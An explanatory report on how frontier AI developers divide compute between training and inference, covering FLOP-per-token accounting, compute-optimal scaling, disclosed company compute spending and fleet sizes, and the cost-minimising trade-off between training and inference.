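# How frontier AI compute may be split between training and inference, and how the supply of data limits it

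## Training compute, inference compute and how they are counted

Companies that build large language models use the same kinds of specialised chip for training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model from a large body of text. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a customer, write code or work through a problem. Both use compute, meaning the arithmetic done on these chips. A company has a roughly fixed number of chips in any one year, so it has to decide how many should train the next model and how many should serve the present one.

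Forecasters need to know how compute is split between training and inference to estimate what AI will do to research or the labour market. Training compute affects how good the models become, and inference compute limits how many copies can run at once. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, points out that the two are partly interchangeable, because a developer can often get the same performance by training more heavily or by using more compute on each answer. Training also consumes human writing, whose supply is finite, so a company could own more chips than it can usefully put into a training run.

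### What one token costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The model is a huge collection of numbers called parameters. To process a token, the chips carry out a forward pass, in which they turn the token into a list of numbers, apply the multiplications and additions in each of the model's layers, and produce a probability for every possible next token. When the model is writing, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

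Training adds a backward pass. The software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned this into a simple count. Nearly all of a forward pass is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. That makes 2 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per parameter per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the reason: the chips must compute one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the values that pass between layers, and each set takes about as much work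 as a forward pass. Two plus four is six, so:

- running a model costs about 2 × parameters × tokens
- training a model costs about 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer makes several passes over the same dataset, the tokens count again each time.

The rules leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. The compute it needs per token grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model has in view. In Kaplan and colleagues' full formula, attention increases the compute for the forward pass by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). They worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens, where the increase for a model 8,192 numbers wide is about 1%, small enough to ignore. At around 98,000 tokens, attention doubles the compute for the same model's forward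 pass. An AI agent that keeps a long history in its context can therefore use much more than 2 FLOP per parameter per token, unless its designers have used a form of attention that needs less compute.

The formulas need another adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which include most recent large models. Many of the layers in these models contain a set of alternative blocks, called "experts", and each token goes through only a few of them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, specifies that the formulas should count only the active parameters, meaning those each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6-FLOP rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure 18 times too high.

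### A worked example

Suppose a dense model, one in which every parameter is active, has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. Training takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it would be enough to run it on 6 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

The number of parameters cancels out of that division. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would take ten times the compute to train, but also ten times the compute to run per token, so the answer would still be 6 trillion tokens. The amount of training text alone therefore determines how many tokens the model could process with the compute used to train it. A shortage of text thus affects estimates of both how much work AI systems could do and how good they get.

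The example run needs a modest amount of hardware. An Nvidia H100, the industry's standard unit for measuring computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI estimates that real training runs reach 30–50% of the advertised speed, because chips sit idle while data moves from memory and between chips. At 40%, the run takes about 35,000 chip-days, or five weeks on 1,000 chips.

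### How much text a model should get

Under the 6-FLOP rule, a compute budget determines the product of model size and data, but not the balance between them. A developer with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could train a large model on less data or a smaller model on more data. Compute-optimal training uses the balance that yields the best model for that budget.

In early work, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of a tenfold increase in compute should go towards a larger model, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their main projections come to about 20 tokens per parameter, whether the model has a billion parameters or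 a trillion. They traced much of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of the same learning-rate schedule (the plan by which adjustments to the model shrink as training proceeds) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

The team then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and took much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

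Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues had only those two runs at large scale. One of their three fitting methods also implies that data should grow slightly faster than parameters, which raises the best ratio by a factor of about 1.7 for every thousandfold increase in compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the near-constant ratio to the empirical finding that a model's error falls at almost the same rate with added parameters as with added text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have confirmed that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, but that one of them found that a lower ratio is best when the text is of higher quality.

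A model trained on much less text than the rule recommends is undertrained. GPT-3 was undertrained, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, because its developers followed the best advice of the time. A company that runs short of text might undertrain a model deliberately. Overtraining means giving a smaller model more text than the rule recommends. This can be sensible because "compute-optimal" takes no account of what happens after training. In the worked example, the developer could halve the model to 50 billion parameters and double the text to 4 trillion tokens. Training would take the same amount of compute and the model would be slightly worse, but it would need half as much compute for each token it processes.

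Developers have mostly moved toward training on more text per active parameter. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, reports that this ratio has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 in models with downloadable weights. The table uses data from Hoffmann and colleagues for the first two models and from an Epoch AI dataset for the others.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
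|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 670 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
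| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, in the last two rows, look heavily overtrained when tokens are divided by active parameters, but they are close to 20 tokens per parameter when all parameters are counted. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, in which the two counts are the same, so it can't be used to decide which count is right for mixture-of-experts models.

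### Training that consists largely of inference

So far "training" has meant pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Further stages follow, and the most expensive of them is now often reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. The model attempts a batch of problems, usually several times each. A checking program or another model scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. The model generates its attempts using the same inference software that companies use to serve customers.

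How much of this is inference depends on whether one counts arithmetic or time. The simplest accounting, used in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), is that each generated token requires 2 FLOP per parameter to write, 2 more for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and 6 for the update. Forward-only work is then 40% of the total. But this assumes that the model learns from every token it processes. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trained an agent on tasks with many steps, put generation at 89% of all FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter to read or write a token and 6 to update on one, that share implies about 24 tokens read or written for each token used in an update.

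Measured by the clock, generation takes up more than the simple FLOP count suggests. Gholipour and colleagues found that it took 49% of the time of a training step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, and they cite measurements by others of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. The chips write each answer one token at a time, and in a synchronised system the whole batch waits for the slowest. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained models to reason in Cantonese, shows the effect. In its larger model the average attempt ran to about 3,700 tokens, but a few stragglers ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. The project's main reinforcement stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all its continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training. (The project built on existing models, so that ratio leaves out the cost of pretraining them.)

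Those 1,697 hours exclude failed attempts, which took another 775. For large companies, the similar distinction between training compute and research compute matters a great deal. Training compute is the compute used in the run or runs that produce one released model. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, including final runs, failed runs, small experiments and data generation. Inference compute is the compute used to run trained models. It covers two uses that are easy to confuse, serving customers and running models internally, for instance to write the company's own code.

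### Chips, operations and dollars

Published compute figures come in three forms. A stock is the number of chips at a given moment, a flow is the number of operations those chips perform over a year, and a bill is what the company pays for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the stock available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing speed of one H100. The estimate counts the chips OpenAI uses, nearly all of which it rents, so a count by owner would assign most of them to Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud providers.

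Calculating how much compute a stock of chips performs requires their speed, how long they run and their utilisation rate. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B is a good check on this calculation, because outsiders know both the hardware used and the size of the model and its training data. According to Epoch AI, the training used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, which at full 16-bit speed would come to 10²⁶ FLOP. The 6-FLOP rule, applied to 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips therefore delivered about 38% of their peak, well within the usual range.

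A company's compute for a year should be calculated from its average stock of chips, because the stock can grow a lot during the year. OpenAI's stock was about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and more than quadrupled during 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, the average over the year was around 900,000, roughly half the year-end figure. At 40% utilisation, that gives about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the year, or some 300 training runs the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying the December stock by twelve months would overstate the year's compute by about a factor of two. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* refers to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which are additions to the stock, rather than to the total stock.

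Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, rating each chip by its peak 8-bit speed. Peak speed is a fair guide to training capacity but is less reliable for inference, which is often limited by memory. Epoch AI started from the supply of memory when it estimated in October 2026 how many agents the world's chips could run (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*).

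Spending is the easiest measure of compute to find because companies report it to investors. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, or a little over $2 per chip-hour for an average of 900,000 H100-equivalents. Forecasters can use this rate to convert roughly between annual spending and the number of chips.

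Splitting spending between training and inference is harder, because accountants sort costs by purpose and not by type of computation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that "cost of revenue" in the prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development includes training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Outside estimates use the same categories. To estimate Anthropic's spending on inference in 2025, Epoch AI took a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue and treated the other 60%, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference for customers. Inference also happens when an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix a bug, or when a reinforcement-learning run generates a million attempts at a problem, but both are counted as research and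 development. A company can therefore report most of its compute spending as research and development while most of its chips are doing forward passes.

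## How AI companies divide their compute today

Anthropic has published more about its compute spending than any other large AI developer, because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus that it filed on October 26 and amended on November 2 to add the third quarter. Estimates for OpenAI rest mostly on press reports and the company's own figures for electrical power. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

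### Anthropic

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Its cost of revenue, which includes the cost of serving paying customers, was $2.38 billion. From these figures, Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. These are upper limits because cost of revenue can include things other than compute. The table shows the outlet's breakdown in billions of dollars.

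| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14× |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3× |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9× |

Tom's Hardware estimated the last two rows. It calculated the most that free access could have cost, subtracted that and the cost of revenue from the total, and treated the remainder, 66% of compute, as a minimum for training, research and internal use.

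The allowance for free access is probably too high. It is $119 million for the first half of 2025, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in that period, which seems to include the cost of free access, at $120 million. If free access cost nothing, the research share for the first half of 2026 would be 73%. By the same method, the share a year earlier was between 52% and 56%, so the share rose under either assumption.

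The amended prospectus is consistent with these totals. Sacra's profile *Anthropic* gives compute expenses of $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion of this in the third quarter, more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the first half. About half of the third-quarter spending, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute costs significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

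A quarterly total doesn't show how Anthropic divided those chips. The company orders much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more at short notice when demand exceeds it, which suggests that customers got a lot of the extra compute and the share used for serving rose. But according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic manages all its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive. The rented chips may therefore have let it keep other chips on research.

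Revenue is a poor guide to how much inference a company runs. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose sixfold between the two half-years in the table. Applying the 40% gross margin that the press reported for 2025 to the first half of 2026 would give a serving cost of $9.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in that period.

Part of that change came from cheaper serving and part from scarcity. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has. The 27% therefore measures the compute Anthropic supplied to customers, who would have used more. The company could have moved chips from research to serving customers, but it would soon have been selling old models. OnlyCFO (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1* that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue.

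### OpenAI and two smaller companies

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction, toward inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported cloud spending as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put research compute at around $5 billion in 2024, which leaves about a quarter of the total for inference. For 2025, Epoch AI reports a roughly even split, which a simple theory of the trade-off also predicts. Each half would be about $8 billion. If these figures are right, OpenAI's spending on inference more than quadrupled in a year, while its spending on research compute grew by about 60%. The growth rate for inference is rough because the 2024 inference figure is the difference between two rounded numbers from different reports.

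One likely reason for the shift is that OpenAI serves around a billion people. Its 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion covers all uses, so it does not show whether the shift has continued.

The next table compares the available splits. Epoch AI compiled the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the companies' listing documents, and the figures for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference for users | Source of the spending figures |
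|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 66–73% | 27–34% | Prospectus |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Listing documents |

Anthropic's range for 2026 depends on how much free access cost. The press figures for its 2025 compute add up to $6.8 billion, a little below the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal took from the draft prospectus, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The totals are close enough to suggest that the press figures for OpenAI, which has yet to publish a prospectus, are usable as rough estimates.

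Z.ai's 5% mostly reflects how little it was selling. It had $27 million of revenue in the period and spent $183 million on research compute. A developer has to pay for research before it has customers, so a high research share in a young company is weak evidence of how it will divide its chips later.

### Inside research compute

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%, using the most recent four quarters of accounts. OpenAI spent over twenty times as much on research compute as either Chinese company, so the pattern isn't limited to very large companies.

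The two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending, but Denain and Wu had to work out the cost of the final runs from estimates of their FLOP. They divided each model's training compute by the FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's uses 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 25% utilisation it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the run takes 3.7 million chip-hours and costs about $8 million at $2.25 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed for utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3.00 an hour, which would put the cost of the same run between $4 million and $19 million.

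They also matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for a model's research some months before releasing it.

MiniMax's 22.6% is the least certain of the three figures. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, in line with the other companies, but this is a lower bound because MiniMax's research total still includes the experiments that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed research total leaves out the cost of hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for chip utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive.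 None of these problems changes the conclusion that final runs are a minority of the spending.

The rest goes to working out what to put into a final training run. Researchers generate data, test ideas at smaller scales, train models that the company never releases, and do basic research that isn't aimed at a particular model. The accounts don't show how much of the remainder goes to each use.

Companies that trail the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from published work and rumour, or train on the outputs of a stronger model. Final training runs should therefore take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu think three uncertain figures are too few to settle the question.

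Final runs are an even smaller share of all compute. OpenAI's cost about $500 million in 2024, or 7% of its cloud spending. If OpenAI had run out of useful text for a bigger final run that year, the shortage would have directly affected only a small part of its fleet, and there would have been plenty of other work for the remaining chips. Because final runs use such a small share, a company can also make its next one several times larger without renting more chips, if it interrupts experiments for a few months.

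### What a dollar of compute buys

All these figures are shares of spending. Converting them to shares of FLOP requires knowing how many FLOP each dollar bought, which varies with the type of work and chip, and with the contract.

Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because engineers tune long runs carefully, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and the rest of research reached 20%, final runs that took 10% of research spending would account for 18% of research FLOP. Inference also uses chips less fully than a final run does, so OpenAI's even split of spending in 2025 was probably not an even split of FLOP. It's hard to tell whether research or inference used more FLOP, because most research also runs below the utilisation of a final run.

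Chip prices also differ between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's stock of chips grew from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, Anthropic paid $1.40–1.50 per hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with about $2 for OpenAI. This may be because Anthropic rents many Trainium chips from Amazon and TPUs from Google, which tend to cost less than Nvidia's chips for the same computing speed. Alternatively, most of the growth may have come late in the year, which would make the average stock smaller and the true price higher. Epoch AI mentions both explanations, along with differences in power efficiency and accounting.

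Spending is also a poor guide to how much Anthropic's compute grew in the third quarter, because half the money went to short-term compute bought at a premium. Compute spending rose 78%, from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. Suppose short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under long contracts, and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter would then have bought only as much as $3.3 billion would under long contracts, and its total compute would have grown by 48%.

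### Which inference counts

Anthropic's cost of revenue excludes the cost of serving people who use Claude for free. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI appears to cover all users, and the clearest evidence is that Epoch describes the inference as serving about a billion people. A fair comparison has to add free use back to Anthropic's figure, so the table of splits gives a range that goes up to 34%.

Companies' internal use of their own models is harder to classify, because it is inference that they count as research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Neither figure measures the share of the company's compute that goes to internal use. But if internal use is growing at a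 similar rate, a company could report that research takes a rising share of its compute without doing any more training.

A third difficulty arises when cloud companies run a developer's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, counts all the revenue as its own, and records the partners' cut as a sales and marketing expense. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips when it hosted OpenAI's models, and OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue. Serving models through cloud companies is therefore fully included in Anthropic's compute but probably not included in OpenAI's.

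Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips equal to up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If OpenAI split its own fleet evenly between training and inference, including that additional 25% would raise the inference share from 50% to 60%. Epoch AI also estimated that inference through cloud partners took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so that share may well be higher now.

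An estimate of how much work OpenAI's models do should include this compute on Microsoft's chips, but an estimate of how much compute OpenAI could move into research should exclude it, since OpenAI may have no power to reassign those chips.

### Estimates of whole fleets

Epoch AI avoids some of the problems with prices by counting chips. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity of its computing. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive, because most of OpenAI's rental contracts run for years. It also assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. It then divides the power among the types of chip and converts each type to H100-equivalents.

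How much computing OpenAI gets from its 1.9 gigawatts depends heavily on its mix of chips. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of two and a half H100s. OpenAI could therefore run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all its chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI also puts a 10% chance on OpenAI's figures including cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for the chips.

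As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its cloud spending and the price of renting chips. This gave 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the first estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 differed more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. OpenAI's fleet grew a little over threefold in 2025 by the spending method and four and a half times by the power method.

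The evidence for the size of Anthropic's fleet is less direct. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI gives this figure a wide margin of error because a company has reasons to skew its estimate of a competitor. Epoch AI also found that the two large Amazon sites linked to Anthropic held about 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million is plausible.

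| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the world's stock of AI chips. This agrees with the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

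Every figure in the table combines research and inference. For OpenAI and Anthropic, forecasters can apply a split based on spending, with the reservations above. They have no comparable basis for Google DeepMind. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, and Epoch AI has to guess how many go to frontier models and basic research, how many to Google's other AI products such as advertising systems, and how many to outside customers (including Anthropic). The boundaries between these uses are unclear, because DeepMind's research also supports Google's main business, and Google can build Gemini into Search and office software. For example, an answer that Gemini writes at the top of a search page could count as inference by a frontier lab or as part of running a search engine. Meta presents the same difficulty, and for both companies forecasters are unsure how many chips the lab has, let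 alone how it divides them.

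## The trade-off between training and inference, and the cheapest split

A company's split of compute between training and inference depends partly on how many customers it has, but the company also has some choice, because more training can reduce the compute needed for each answer. If customers get the same quality either way, the company should pick the combination that costs least in total.

### Ways to exchange one for the other

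Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, measured how far developers could take several of these exchanges between training and inference compute. They reported the results in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and counted an exchange as efficient if saving 1% of one type of compute required less than about 6% more of the other.

Three techniques use more training compute to save inference compute. The first, overtraining, trains a smaller model on more text. Villalobos and Atkinson rewrote Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model's error in terms of training and inference compute. They found that developers could cut inference compute by a factor of about 5, at the same error, if they increased training compute by a factor of about 16. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, this would mean using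 20 billion parameters and about 160 trillion tokens, or 80 times as much text. With Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model less than about a tenth of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's error, however much text it was trained on.

Pruning removes parameters after training. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer deletes the 20% of parameters closest to zero, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. Ten rounds leave about a tenth of the parameters and take about 4.5 times the compute of training once, rather than ten times, because the model shrinks with each round. In the largest image models tested, this cut inference compute tenfold for about five times the training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that language models would benefit as much, because those image models probably had more parameters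 than they needed.

In distillation, the developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. The developer pays for both models but then needs to serve only the small one. Epoch AI lists distillation among the techniques that save inference compute but gives no measured range for it.

Other techniques save training compute by using more inference. Game-playing programs, for example, use search to examine many possible continuations before choosing a move. Villalobos and Atkinson tested this trade-off on the board game Hex. Among weak players, a program with a tenth of the training compute needed about 40 times as much inference to play equally well. Near perfect play, 13 times as much inference could make up for having a fortieth of the training compute, though at perfect play no further trade was possible.

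Language models can also write out longer reasoning before they answer. Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't measure a range for this in 2023, because developers mostly either used the technique or didn't. In late 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which was trained to reason at length. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that on some science and mathematics tests, reasoning improved scores as much as using ten times the training compute would have.

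Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Its value depends on how much work it takes to check the answers. A computer can run thousands of candidate programs against a set of tests, so extra attempts at a coding problem keep helping even after many tries. If checking takes a lot of work, the developer has to use an imperfect filter to choose a few answers, and the gains soon level off.

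The table gives the widest exchange that Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training | Inference | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | More training, less inference |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | More training, less inference |
| Search, in Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 | Less training, more inference |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | Less training, more inference |
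| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | Less training, more inference |

The figures for tasks whose answers are easy to check are the least reliable. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their curve over twice the range of their data, and on an easier set of mathematics problems the gains eventually leveled off.

Combining techniques can widen the trade-off. In the board game Hex, overtraining and search together gave a trade-off range almost equal to the sum of their separate ranges. But techniques that work in the same way tend to interfere with each other, as overtraining and pruning probably do, since both shrink the model. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected combinations to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude of compute on most tasks.

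In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), which draws on these results, using 10 to 100 times as much inference has the same effect as a training run ten times larger. The model also has a ceiling beyond which more inference cannot replace a larger training run.

### Deriving the cheapest split

These ranges apply to the compute for a single answer. A company's total inference compute is that amount multiplied by the number of answers, so a technique that halves the compute per answer also halves the total if demand stays the same. Epoch AI used this relationship to work out the cheapest split.

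Let T be training compute and I be total inference compute. Suppose that increasing T by β orders of magnitude would allow I to fall by α orders of magnitude with no change in quality.

1. The company moves a small distance t along this trade-off. Training becomes T × 10^(βt) and inference becomes I × 10^(−αt).
2. Its total compute is now T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).
3. If the original split was the cheapest, a tiny move in either direction leaves the total unchanged. The derivative of the total at t = 0 must therefore be zero, which gives βT − αI = 0.
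4. So βT = αI. Training takes α/(α+β) of the total, and inference takes β/(α+β).

A small move raises training by β% and lowers inference by α%. The company should keep moving until the extra training costs as much as the inference it saves.

Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference, and each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute it needs to a tenth. If it increases training tenfold, it uses 10 zettaFLOP for each, and its total falls from 101 to 20. A further tenfold increase in training would bring the total back to 101.

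Now suppose that each extra order of magnitude of training compute saves two of inference, so α = 2 and β = 1, and the company has 300 zettaFLOP, split evenly at 150 each. Adding 0.1 orders of magnitude of training (26%) saves 0.2 of inference (37%), so training rises to 189, inference falls to 95, and the total drops to 283. The even split therefore used more compute than necessary. Under the rule, the company would use 200 for training and 100 for inference. The same change from there raises the total to 315 (252 for training and 63 for inference), and the reverse change raises it to about 317.

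The even split in this example cost only about 6% more than 283, the least that any split could cost for the same quality. Total cost changes little near the minimum. With a one-for-one exchange, a company that puts 73% into training pays 13% more than it would for the same quality with an even split, while one that puts 90% into training pays 67% more. Because companies lose little by missing the optimum slightly, the rule predicts the rough ratio of training to inference better than the exact shares.

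The ranges in the table give training shares from 37% for overtraining to 67% for repeated sampling when checking answers takes little compute. Epoch AI points out that the best split would give one side ten times as much compute as the other only if α and β also differed by a factor of ten, which none of the measurements suggest.

The table shows averages over the whole range of each technique, but the rule depends on the exchange rate at the company's current position. With overtraining, this rate changes a lot. Compute-optimal training by definition uses the least training compute for a given model quality, so making the model slightly smaller at the same quality adds almost no training compute. Any company that expects to serve customers should therefore overtrain at least a little.

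Shrinking the model further takes increasingly more training compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model 2.6 times smaller than the compute-optimal one needs 3.9 times as much text and 1.5 times as much training compute to be equally good. At that size, making the model another 1% smaller takes about 1% more training compute, so this size minimizes total compute when training and inference use equal amounts. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so with an even split the model processes three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. A company that expects more use than this should overtrain further.

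### Newer measurements

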